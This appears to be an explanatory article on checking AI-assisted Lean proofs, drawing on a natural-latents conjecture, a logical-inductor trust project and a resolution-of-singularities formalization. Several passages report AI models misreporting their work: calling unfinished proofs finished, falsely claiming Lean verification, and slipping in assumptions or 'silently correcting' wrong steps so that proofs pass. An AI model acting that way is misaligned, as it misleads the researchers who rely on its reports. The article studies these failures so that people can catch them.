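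They hoped to prove it with three simple summaries: a constant, X itself and Y itself. The best of these has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). If every random summary had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, the conjecture would follow. A reader showed that this approach cannot work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, but each of the three summaries has an error of k bits. A general proof would have to find a better summary in each such case.

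Harwood and Gillen had no good leads on the problem. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it "in the next year or two" and thought it would make a good test case.

### Lorell's month with models and Lean

It took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying ways to use the strongest available models to find a proof, mainly by having them translate arguments into Lean and prove them there. He posted the result, which showed that the theorem holds with C = 1771, on 11 August 2026. He did not try to explain where the number came from.

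With such a large constant, the theorem is of little use for most pairs of variables. If X and Y have two values each, the constant summary never has an error above 1 bit, so the theorem with C = 1771 adds nothing unless V's total error is below about 0.0006 bits. The theorem was valuable because it showed that a single constant works for variables of any size, which people had failed to prove in a year of work.

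At least two other people had set models to work on the same conjecture without success. One used up spare tokens on it before a weekly limit reset. The other was the reader who gave up on Fable after three weeks, with the Lean version always "only a couple more sessions" away. Lorell may have succeeded because he gave the problem more attention, set the models up better or was lucky, but nobody has compared the attempts. Requiring a Lean proof also helped in the three-week attempt, because the user could tell that the work was unfinished even when Fable's prose described it as finished.

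### How readers checked the proof

According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), readers should test a Lean proof that a model helped to write before they trust it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) summarizes the tests as four questions: does the formal statement match the author's claim, does the file compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel also accept the proof?

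For Lorell's theorem, the best evidence on the first question is the statement written independently by hand. If Lorell's version had contained an extra assumption or a weaker definition of the errors, the code that derives the handwritten statement from it should have failed. This was a realistic concern because the researcher who wrote that code had seen models add assumptions to make their job easier. Comparator's checks answered the questions about compiling and axioms.

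Opus 5 carried out a similar check on a later version of the proof. It reported that all 8,734 steps of the build had succeeded from a clean copy, that no `sorry` remained, and that `#print axioms` gave this list:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's three usual axioms, so the proof does not depend on an added assumption. The list of axioms a proof depends on can change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line proof that depends on two of these axioms in one release of Lean and on all three in the next, because of a change in Lean's own library.

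None of the contributors mentioned checking the theorem with a second kernel. That gap is minor compared with the risk of describing the theorem wrongly. When Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Smaller constants and more variables

Within weeks, readers and their models were competing to lower the constant.

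| Result | How people established it |
|---|---|
| C = 1771 is enough | Lean proof, by Lorell with models |
| 698 is enough | Lean proof, found by Fable |
| 517, then 96, is enough | Lean proofs |
| Less than 7 is enough | Lean proof that combines several people's work |
| C must be at least 1.948, then 1.96 | Explicit examples |
| C must be more than 2 | Computer proof outside Lean |

The newest upper bound is therefore below 7, better than the 9 in the false lemma. For variables with two values each, the theorem now gives a nontrivial bound whenever V's error is below about 0.14 bits.

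The lower bounds come from pairs for which every deterministic summary is provably much worse than a particular random one. The example that pushed the bound past 2 uses 30 points on a circle. It was checked with interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number so that rounding cannot affect the conclusion. Lorell's tests had suggested that the constant was about 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure. Both estimates were too low, as was the result of the search behind the false lemma. A reader has since proved in Lean that 2 is enough in the binary case, so no search confined to that case could have found a ratio above 2.

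The work on the constant also produced a mismatch between the announcement and the formal result. When Opus 5 checked the proof of 698, it noticed that this number applied to an intermediate quantity and that the main theorems in the file still had 1771. Someone who read only the announcement would have thought the file already contained the improved theorem.

A more serious mistake came when a contributor extended the theorem to any number of variables, "thanks primarily to GPT 5.6". The contributor read the formal statements and definitions and was happy with them, and noticed that the proof was about the wrong kind of latent only after another reader asked about the error measure. The proof was meant to assume strong redundancy, where any one variable is enough to work out V, but the Lean version assumed weak redundancy, where it takes all but one of the variables.

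The two conditions are easy to confuse because they are the same for two variables. With more variables, they can be very different. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a biased die give a good estimate of the bias, but a single roll gives almost no information about it. The contributor later published Lean proofs for both conditions and every condition between them. The constant in these theorems depends on the number of variables.

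### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One contributor disliked the form of Lorell's theorem because it bounds the sum of the errors. The deterministic summary may therefore have a larger mediation error than V if its other errors are small enough to keep the sum within the bound. The contributor's stronger conjecture, which Opus 5 refuted, would have ruled this out. The general form of the counterexample also explains why the sum is easier to control.

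Let V show X with probability λ and be blank otherwise. Its errors are then

mediation: (1 − λ) × I(X;Y)

redundancy: λ × H(X|Y)

For the coin and its copy with λ = 0.1, these are 0.4779 and 0.0469 bits. The smallest redundancy error of any deterministic summary that the stronger conjecture allows is 0.4690 bits, ten times V's. In general, the factor is 1/λ.

This is the same device that Wentworth and Lorell used in the false proof to make their errors small. It is harmless when the errors are summed. Each of V's errors is a weighted average of the errors of the constant and of X, so V's total error is the same weighted average of their totals, 0.9 × 0.5310 + 0.1 × 0.4690 = 0.5248. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers averaged, so one of the two deterministic summaries always does at least as well as V.

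The hard cases for Lorell's theorem are random summaries that do not reveal how they were mixed. A reader who sees a blank knows that V is showing nothing, but the random V in the earlier table is always 0 or 1, and nobody can tell from the value whether a coin decided it. Hiding this information can only lower the redundancy errors, which is how that V gets its total down to 0.2695. Harwood and Gillen had tried to prove the conjecture by treating random summaries as mixtures of deterministic ones. The same fact gave them an inequality in the wrong direction. It showed that a mixture's redundancy error is at most the average error of the summaries in it, but they needed to show that it could not be much less.

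Opus 5 also suggested weaker versions that its example does not refute. One lets the deterministic summary have up to K times V's mediation error, for some fixed K above 1. If K is 2, the constant summary is allowed when λ is at most one half, and for larger λ the factor 1/λ is below 2. Another multiplies the mediation error by a fixed weight before adding the errors, and Lorell's theorem is the case with weight 1.

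### What nobody had learned from the proof

In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) argues that in proving that software meets its specification, if the statement is correct, then at least in theory only the existence of a proof matters. An engineer who wants to know whether a program is safe to run doesn't also need to understand the proof.

Wentworth and Lorell had wanted insight as well as a proof. The false proof of 2025 had come with what they took to be new insights, such as that the values of an optimal summary fall into groups, which they called "a big and very welcome surprise". The Lean proof came with no such explanation. A reader asked Lorell whether the problem had been so difficult because of a missing theory in which the proof would be short, or because the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell, who had not studied the details of the proof closely, replied that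 he had no idea and hoped that a simpler proof would reveal more.

He also wanted a smaller constant because, if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds. A nearly exact bound would have to follow the structure of the problem more closely. The contributor who brought the constant below 7 rewrote the whole argument as a single proof and published a blueprint, a readable outline that accompanies the Lean code. Another reader had promised to spend however long it took to understand a proof with a small constant, which is still work for people who know what they want the theorem for.

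In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". But a year later, the contributor who had proposed the stronger conjecture did not consider the problem particularly important for the wider research program, compared with many other questions. The contributor had used many tokens on it but little working time, and had found it a fun challenge.

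## Trust between logical inductors: when the checked statement is not the intended one

Lorell's readers could compare his theorem with a formal statement that someone else had written by hand. *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a project in agent foundations that had no such statement. The author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, were studying when one reasoner should trust another. They worked through the mathematics in long conversations with AI models. The author asked for everything to be verified in Lean but had not read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements.

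### Probabilities for mathematical claims

The project's reasoners are logical inductors, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore be certain of the digit without calculating it.

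Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. A separate process slowly proves theorems while traders buy and sell at the market's prices. A market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

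Suppose the market charges 70 cents for the claim that a certain program outputs 0 and 50 cents for the claim that it outputs 1. At most one of these can be true, so a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. One such mistake is allowed, because the profit is limited. But if the market kept making it for program after program, the trader's profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid it, even for programs that nobody has run.

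Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm for this as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. They also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its own future probabilities more than its present ones. The project is about whether one inductor can learn to trust a different one in this way, when one stands for a person and the other for an AI.

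### When to let an expert decide

For a definition of trust, the author turned to *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), a philosophy paper. In its terms, a person totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

In words, if the person learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, the person's own estimate becomes at least t too.

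Suppose the world is in state a or state b, which the person considers equally likely, and X is a bet that wins $1 in state a and loses $1 in state b. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert who assigns probability 0.8 to state a when it is true and 0.9 to state b when it is true. Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert", who assigns only 0.2 to whichever state is true.

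| | Estimate of X in state a | Estimate of X in state b | Person's estimate of X on hearing "at least 0.6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Anti-expert | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |

The expert meets the condition and the anti-expert does not. The table also shows why the condition uses "at least". When the expert's estimate is 0.6, the person can work out that the state is a and raises their own estimate to 1. A rule requiring the person to adopt the expert's estimate exactly would fail here, even though this expert clearly deserves trust.

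Dorst and colleagues prove that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when the person would let the expert make any decision, assuming the two want the same things. In the example, the expert always bets on the right state and wins $1, the anti-expert always loses, and the person wins nothing on average.

Small changes to the condition can break this theorem. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was enough to trust the expert's probabilities for claims, instead of the expert's estimates of all quantities. Two of the coauthors, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, used a computer to find a counterexample with three states, to which the person assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The person trusts the expert's probability for every claim about which state is true, but they disagree about a bet that pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states. Whichever state is true, the expert expects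 to gain at least 0.3 and so accepts the bet, while the person expects to lose 0.26.

The project's goal is to use logical induction to model both human progress in science and philosophy and the improvement of AI systems over time. In that model, the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI becomes mathematical. The answer might help explain when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, goes well or badly.

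Herrmann and colleagues had already applied the condition to AI. They found that if the AI's values may differ from the person's, delegating every decision makes sense only if the two are almost perfectly aligned, while delegating a limited range of decisions can make sense with much less alignment. But they assumed that both the person and the AI are ideal Bayesians, who already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Logical inductors don't, so the author and Berns tried to find out which of the earlier results still hold for them. Berns concentrated on negative results, and the author on positive ones.

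### Questioning the model instead of reading the files

By the time of the post, the author had spent about two months on this kind of work, mainly using Claude Opus 4.8 through the coding tool Claude Code and occasionally asking GPT 5.5 for a second opinion. The author and Berns talked once a week. They also sent each other summaries written by the models, along with the full conversations, so that each could ask a model for a new summary of whatever seemed most interesting.

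The author studied the proofs in ordinary prose, as one would read a mathematics paper, instead of reading the formal statements and letting Lean's kernel check the proofs. To find out what Lean had verified, the author asked the model how the Lean proofs had gone and whether they formalized the claims in the written explanation.

Several times, this exposed big gaps between what the model had claimed and what Lean had verified. The author assumed there were more. The post doesn't describe the gaps or give the number of theorems, so it is hard to judge what share of the problems the questions caught. But it shows that "Claude verified it in Lean" was sometimes false in an important way, even for a user who had asked for Lean proofs from the start.

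The author was not confident that AI had made the work faster. Talking to a model shifted the author's attention from the mathematics toward intuitions, which made it hard to compare working with and without AI. But with Opus 4.8, the author felt able for the first time to "just keep going and keep making progress". A reader of the post recalled an interview in which Terence Tao estimated that papers like his current ones would take five times longer without AI. Tao added that without AI those papers would have had fewer plots and calculations, and that the hardest part of a problem still required pen and paper.

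### What has to match

The results are informative about trust in AI only if the Lean statements match the written explanations, the explanations match the author's intuitions, and the intuitions match reality, none of which Lean guarantees.

Suppose the explanation of a theorem reads "the person eventually trusts the AI". A model might translate this into Lean in either of two ways, where `Trusts n` means that the person trusts the AI on day n:

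```lean
∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, Trusts n
∀ N, ∃ n ≥ N, Trusts n
```

The top line means that from some day N on, the person trusts the AI every day. The bottom line means only that after any given day, there is a later day on which the person trusts the AI. It would be true even if the person trusted the AI on just one day in every thousand. If the model proves the bottom line and reports that the person eventually trusts the AI, the Lean statement does not match the explanation.

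If the model proves the top line, the explanation is accurate but may still not match the intuition. Someone who wonders whether to trust an AI probably has the next few years in mind, but the theorem gives no upper bound on N. This is a concern for logical inductors because the known bounds are poor.

Even a theorem that captures the intuition may rest on a bad model of the world. The author lists several ways in which this model is too simple. It leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one. Its decision theory is naive about cases where others have predicted an agent's choice. It also covers only outer alignment, which is choosing the right objective for an AI, and not whether the trained system will pursue that objective.

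Lean can make such weaknesses harder to see. The author argues that publishing an impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that an economist had thought the matter through, because the mathematics took so much work. An AI model now produces impressive mathematics for whatever idea the user suggests, and if the proof doesn't work, it is easy to add an assumption that makes it work.

### Theorems that pass and say nothing

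An added assumption can make a theorem worthless in two ways. It can contradict another assumption:

```lean
theorem trust_the_expert (expert own t : Int)
    (h1 : expert ≥ t) (h2 : expert < t) : own ≥ t := by
  omega
```

Here `expert` is the expert's estimate and `own` is the person's estimate after hearing it, both whole numbers for simplicity. The conclusion is what the trust condition requires. But `h1` is the assumption that the expert's estimate is at least t, and `h2` is the assumption that it is below t. No numbers satisfy both, so the theorem applies to no case. As with the false axiom `bad_assumption`, anything follows from these assumptions, so Lean would also accept the opposite conclusion, `own < t`, with the same proof.

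This contradiction is easy to spot in a three-line theorem, but in a long project `h1` might be part of the definition of an expert and `h2` part of the definition of a market, several files apart. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a real case in a collection of competition problems. The formal version of one problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence. But under the definition it used, Lean could easily prove that there was always a smaller one, so the assumption could never hold.

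A model can introduce a contradiction just by choosing the wrong type of number. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took correct steps from mathematical arguments, altered them to make them wrong, and had eight systems translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement, which nobody can prove. One alteration changed a 45 to a 51. A system called Kimina declared x to be a real number when translating the correct step, but a natural number when translating the wrong one. The step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the wrong conclusion became provable.

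Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. It was common in all four systems trained specifically for translation, and significantly rarer in general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7. It is especially misleading for a theorist who uses Lean to find mistakes, because they can submit a faulty argument and get back a valid proof of a different statement.

An assumption can also contain the conclusion:

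```lean
def Reliable (expert own t : Int) : Prop :=
  expert ≥ t → own ≥ t

theorem reliable_experts_deserve_trust (expert own t : Int)
    (h : Reliable expert own t) (h1 : expert ≥ t) : own ≥ t :=
  h h1
```

The theorem assumes its conclusion, although its name suggests a discovery about reliable experts. `Reliable` is defined to mean that if the expert's estimate is at least t, then so is the person's, which is exactly what the theorem concludes. The proof, `h h1`, just applies the assumption. Unlike the contradictory theorem, this one applies to many real cases, but it adds nothing to what the user already assumed about them.

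The command `#print axioms` doesn't reveal either problem, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem, not an axiom. Comparator would catch them only if someone had first written down the intended statement.

Other worthless statements have no suspicious assumptions. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists patterns to look for in machine translations of algebra problems, such as a theorem whose conclusion is simply `True`, or one that asserts that some x exists without requiring anything of it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One omits the requirement that the set is nonempty, which makes the theorem false. Another reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", so it means only that for every point there is one where the function's value is at least as high, which is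 trivial because every point satisfies this with itself. According to Mohammad and Sheikh, current translation systems accept all three.

Programs can find some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problems from five widely used collections and their variants, and got 4,833 warnings. Lean could confirm the fault in 398 of these cases, for instance by proving that the assumptions were contradictory or by finding numbers that refuted the theorem. A person or a model has to judge the other warnings, and no check of this kind can determine whether a consistent statement is the intended one.

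A theorist can also test a definition on cases with known answers. A Lean definition of total trust should accept the expert in the table above and reject both the anti-expert and the expert in the three-state example. A definition that covered only probabilities for claims, and not all quantities, would pass the first two tests but wrongly accept the expert in the third. A theorist can rule out contradictory assumptions by having Lean confirm one example that satisfies them all.

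### How well models find the mismatches

The author relied on a model to report what the Lean files stated. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests how well models do a similar task. The team collected 460 pairs of an informal statement and a Lean version, most of them with background definitions. Four experts spent about eight person-months marking which phrase corresponds to which piece of Lean code, and whether the two mean the same. They found 750 defects across 296 of the Lean statements.

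Eight models then had to produce the same kind of annotation. GPT-6 Astra did best on the main score, F1. This score combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, and it gives partial credit for marking roughly the right phrase.

| GPT-6 Astra's results | |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging whether a statement is faithful overall | 93.1% |
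| F1 score for finding the defects | 47.8% |
| Defective statements in which it found every defect | 34.3% |
| The same, for statements with two or more defects | 4.5% |

The accuracy figure is an average over faithful and unfaithful statements. GPT-6 Astra usually noticed that something was wrong with an unfaithful statement, but it rarely found every defect. When there were exactly two defects, it found one of them in 68 percent of cases and seldom found both. A theorist who fixes the reported defect may then wrongly believe the statement is correct. Asking the same question again helps only a little. Averaged over the models, nearly two thirds of the defects went unnoticed in all three attempts.

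Opus 4.8, the main model in the trust project, was among the seven models with lower F1 scores, but the benchmark is only loosely comparable to that project. The benchmark models worked without a person who understood the mathematics and could question them about a suspicious step, and the developers set most of the stronger models to medium effort. The project's author also mainly needed to know whether there was a gap, and GPT-6 Astra did that part well.

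Even so, a theory contains many statements. If a theorem depends on ten definitions, a model that judges each correctly 93.1 percent of the time will judge all ten correctly only about 49 percent of the time, if its errors are independent.

The models also struggled when a statement's meaning depended on missing context. For 85 statements, Feng, Mao and colleagues removed the background that settled what the informal version meant, so that the right answer was "cannot tell". GPT-6 Astra gave that answer 28.2 percent of the time and otherwise chose a reading itself. When the researchers supplied the background, it judged both possible readings correctly in 96.9 percent of cases. Textbooks provide such background, but someone writing up a new theory may leave some of it out without noticing.

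People miss these mismatches too. One of the benchmark's examples comes from a linear algebra textbook that uses the letter F for either the real or the complex numbers. An earlier expert-curated collection contained a Lean version that covered only the complex numbers, which other experts later corrected.

### Is it enough to read the statement?

A defender of Lean could reply that none of this takes much work, because a person has to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. The trust project's author could have done that but chose not to.

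For much of mathematics, the reply is right. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem took eleven days and six billion tokens (words or word fragments) of output. But the theorem is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone who knows a little Lean can read that statement in a minute, and the definitions of whole numbers and powers come from shared libraries that many people have checked. Experts who reviewed Claude's work thought that many of its own definitions were poor. That is a problem for people who want to build on the proof, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem, because the mathematicians supplied the final statement themselves and it does not use Claude's definitions.

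Lorell's theorem takes somewhat longer to read, but it needs only finite probability distributions and a few standard measures of information. A theorem about trust between logical inductors needs much more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the logical induction criterion in one sentence: a market satisfies it, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. To check this sentence in Lean, a reader has to check the definitions of a market, a deductive process, a trader, efficient computation and exploitation, which take up about seven pages in *Logical Induction*.

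The reader then has to check what the project adds: whether the person and the AI learn theorems from the same deductive process, whether the person can see all of the AI's probabilities or only some, on which day the person learns that the AI's estimate is at least t, and how large an error the theorem allows. If any of these were wrong, the proof would still be valid, but it would prove a different theorem. The right answers aren't in any shared library, and few people besides the author and Berns know what they should be.

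Better tools will reduce some of this work. Claude Code alone, given four attempts at each passage, produced Lean translations with the right meaning for 41.9 percent of a set of research-level passages that had no public Lean translation. With the system that Jana and colleagues built, it succeeded for 79.8 percent. But those passages spelled out every definition and assumption. An alignment theorist who changes a definition has to write out the new version just as fully, then recheck every statement that uses it.

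A theorist also cannot tell from reading the statement whether the theory is a good model of reality. That requires knowing which assumptions the argument depends on and what happens without them. People who derive a result themselves learn much of this along the way, for example when an attempt fails until they add a condition. Someone who receives a finished proof has to work it out afterwards. The author calls this unfinished work a kind of "intellectual debt", and quotes a brother's remark that "digging out of AI knowledge holes is a huge undertaking".

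By the time of the post, the author had spent a couple of weeks slowly going through the results and rewriting them by hand to make sure of understanding them. A rough draft was at least another two weeks away. In the meantime, the author published the conversations, summaries and meeting recordings so that others could join in, and warned that some of the contents were probably AI slop.

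## Formalizing resolution of singularities for learning theory

The trust project produced new theorems about new definitions, so its author had no textbook to compare them with. By contrast, in October 2026 the alignment nonprofit Resolution published a Lean formalization of a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Hironaka won the Fields Medal in 1970 partly for this work, according to HLF Foundation's *We Bid Farewell to Heisuke Hironaka* (2026). The theorem is about "resolution of singularities", a way to simplify shapes that have sharp points or cross themselves. Because the proof was already known, the project tests how well AI agents can translate mathematics into Lean on a large scale, not whether they can discover new mathematics.

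Resolution, formerly called Sequent, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to speed up rigorous alignment research. It focuses on theory partly because, it argues, theory is easier to automate. Its interest in resolution of singularities, a theorem of pure geometry, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. In classical statistics, a single setting of the parameters is best, and the loss rises around it like the sides of a bowl. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings. For example, if a toy model predicts y = a·b·x but y does not depend on x, the model is right whenever a or b is 0. Its best parameters therefore form two lines that cross at the origin, and the point where they cross is a singularity.

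The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. Researchers who use it study the set of parameters that bring a model closest to the truth. They use a change of parameters that resolves the set's singularities to derive properties such as the generalization error, which is the error on new examples (Topos Institute, 2023).

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its probability over all possible parameters. The learner's free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the data in advance. For a large number of examples n, and leaving out smaller terms,

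F ≈ n·L + λ log n

Here L is the lowest average loss that any parameters achieve, and λ is the learning coefficient. The volume of parameters whose average loss is within ε of L shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so a small λ means that many parameter settings are nearly optimal.

For example, if a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the loss is at most ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2.

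The same exponents appear in the free energy. The learner weights each parameter by e^(−n × loss), and the total weight around the minimum is about 1.77/n^(1/2) for w² and 1.81/n^(1/4) for w⁴. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total, which is (1/2) log n for w² and (1/4) log n for w⁴, plus constants.

Suppose one model has a solution of each kind, with the same loss and the same prior probability density around both. After 10,000 examples, the learner puts about ten times as much probability on the w⁴ solution as on the other, and after 100 million examples, about a hundred times as much.

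Alignment researchers want to predict such preferences because two solutions can do equally well on the training examples while one follows the intended rule and the other relies on a shortcut that fails in new situations. The formula also predicts when a preference will change. Suppose a complicated solution has an average loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but its λ is 50 and the simple one's is 20. With n examples, the difference in loss favors the complicated solution by 0.001n, and the difference in λ favors the simple one by 30 log n. The learner therefore prefers the simple solution up to about 386,000 examples and the complicated one after that.

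However, engineers do not train neural networks by Bayesian updating, and the formula is only an approximation for large n. Researchers need separate evidence that real training tends toward the same solutions.

### From crossings to products of powers

With several parameters, λ is easy to find if the loss is a product of powers, such as u^p · v^q. If the parameters come from a change of coordinates that stretches areas by u^h · v^k, then λ is the smaller of (h + 1)/p and (k + 1)/q. The loss of the first toy model, a²b², is already a product of powers and needs no change of coordinates, so h = k = 0 and λ = 1/2.

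The function a² + b² is not a product of powers of a and b. Substituting a = s and b = s·t turns it into s²(1 + t²), where the second factor doesn't affect λ because it is never zero. The substitution multiplies areas by |s|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A direct calculation gives the same value, because the disk where a² + b² is at most ε has area πε, which is proportional to ε¹.

Mathematicians call this substitution a blow-up. The new coordinate t is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (a, b), so the blow-up replaces the origin with a separate point for every direction. Two lines that crossed at the origin have different slopes, so they no longer meet.

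Some shapes need several blow-ups. If the toy model predicts y = (a² − b³)·x, its best parameters form the curve a² = b³, which has a sharp point at the origin. Three blow-ups in a row amount to the substitution a = s³u, b = s²u. With Mathlib, Lean can check the result in one line:

```lean
example (s u : ℝ) : (s^3 * u)^2 - (s^2 * u)^3 = s^6 * u^2 * (1 - u) := by ring
```

The loss is the square of this expression, s¹²u⁴(1 − u)², and the substitution scales areas by s⁴u. The factors s, u and 1 − u give 5/12, 2/4 and 1/2, and λ is the smallest of these, 5/12. Similar substitutions cover the points that this one misses, and none gives a smaller value.

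| Loss | Best parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | One point | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | One point | 1/4 |
| a² + b² | One point | 1 |
| a²b² | Two crossing lines | 1/2 |
| (a² − b³)² | A curve with a sharp point | 5/12 |

The curve in the last row has a coefficient of 1/2 away from its sharp point. The coefficient is lower at the sharp point, the singularity, because more nearby parameters are almost right. With enough data, the learner therefore concentrates its probability there.

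In each of these examples, someone had to find a substitution that worked. Hironaka proved that some series of blow-ups always works, for any number of variables, as long as the equations use a number system of characteristic 0, meaning one like the real numbers, where adding 1 to itself never leads back to 0. It follows that λ exists for every model the theory covers and is always a positive fraction. The original proof takes up more than 200 journal pages, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Resolution of singularities*.

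### A week of translation

Resolution's account of the work, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 478* (2026), begins with a researcher and AI agents writing two plans. One was short and meant for people to read. The other was 112 pages long and divided the proof into small steps that closely followed the published literature.

The researcher then handed the long plan to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents. Some agents worked out mathematics in prose, others wrote Lean, and others did supporting jobs such as checking that the project was on track. Resolution says that the agents needed little else besides the plan and some instructions distilled from its earlier autoformalization projects.

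The main run lasted from September 4 to September 10, with a final audit the next day, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). The researcher intervened about 30 times, or roughly four times a day. EconoTimes does not describe these interventions, so the count doesn't show how much the agents depended on the researcher's knowledge. Some may have been as simple as restarting a stalled agent, while others may have required an expert to notice that a definition was wrong.

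The agents produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, or almost one line per second for seven days. Dividing Resolution's figures by the number of lines gives the following averages.

| | Total | Per line of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 100 billion | 167,000 |
| Input tokens not read from the cache | 10 billion | 17,000 |
| Output tokens | 300 million | 500 |
| Estimated token cost | $135,000 | 22.5 cents |

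The input is so large because an agent rereads its instructions, the plan and the surrounding code at almost every step. Ninety percent of the input came from a cache of recently processed text, which providers charge much less to read again. A line of Lean rarely takes more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the 500 output tokens per line were probably prose mathematics, reasoning, messages between agents and failed attempts.

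The $135,000 covers tokens, not the researcher's salary. Resolution also did substantial refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) after the run. A low cost per line doesn't show that the work was efficient, because a proof half as long at the same total price would cost more per line, 45 cents, and be easier to maintain.

This is still a small expense for an organization with Resolution's budget. Clark argues that few people used to attempt such work because it took so much money and time, and that even a startup can now include it in a research plan.

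Mathematicians had already done much of the preparation over decades. Kollár (2005) explains that Hironaka's successors have worked mainly on understanding and simplifying his proof. Kollár describes the method as robust because someone can change a basic definition and usually adapt the other parts to fit, but small changes in definitions and presentation can also make the proof much simpler. The robustness probably helps agents recover from an awkward choice. The plan is still important because these details matter, and a poor choice of published proof could have added many thousands of lines to the formalization.

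A formalization of the Poincaré conjecture from the same month also relied on earlier human work. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture, which is about which three-dimensional shapes are equivalent to a sphere, in 2002 and 2003 in three terse preprints totaling fewer than 70 pages. Mathematicians and AI agents did most of the formalization in half a month, according to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), but they mainly followed a book of more than 500 pages in which John Morgan and Gang Tian had filled in the details. Neither project shows that agents could have worked as quickly from a proof with gaps. In agent foundations, where few people have rewritten anyone else's proofs, a theorist would usually have to write the detailed version first.

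### Which theorem the code proves

Mathematicians use the name "resolution of singularities" for several theorems, some much stronger than others. The strong version that Kollár gives in *Resolution of Singularities* has six conditions. For every shape X in characteristic 0, there is a shape X′ and a map from X′ to X such that:

1. X′ is smooth, so it has no singularities.
2. The map is a series of blow-ups, each along a smooth set.
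3. The map changes nothing where X was already smooth.
4. The points of X′ that lie over the singularities form pieces that meet only as coordinate planes do.
5. The construction is compatible with smooth maps between shapes.
6. It is also compatible with enlarging the number system.

Learning theorists need a version that includes the fourth condition for the loss function, because that condition turns the loss into a product of powers. They also need something like the second condition. Without it, anyone could "resolve" the curve a² = b³ by deleting its sharp point. The rest of the curve is smooth and unchanged, the fourth condition holds automatically because no remaining point maps to the singularity, and the other conditions hold too. A Lean theorem without the second condition would therefore have a short, valid proof but be useless for learning theory, because the deleted point is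 the one that lowers λ to 5/12.

This does not mean that Resolution made such a mistake. EconoTimes reports that the project covers Hironaka's result and later treatments for schemes and analytic spaces. Schemes are the general spaces of modern algebraic geometry. Analytic spaces allow equations with convergent power series as well as polynomials. Learning theorists need the analytic version because a neural network's loss is usually not a polynomial. For example, a network that uses the smooth function tanh can have an analytic loss. The theorem does not directly cover the many networks that use ReLU, a function with a kink at zero.

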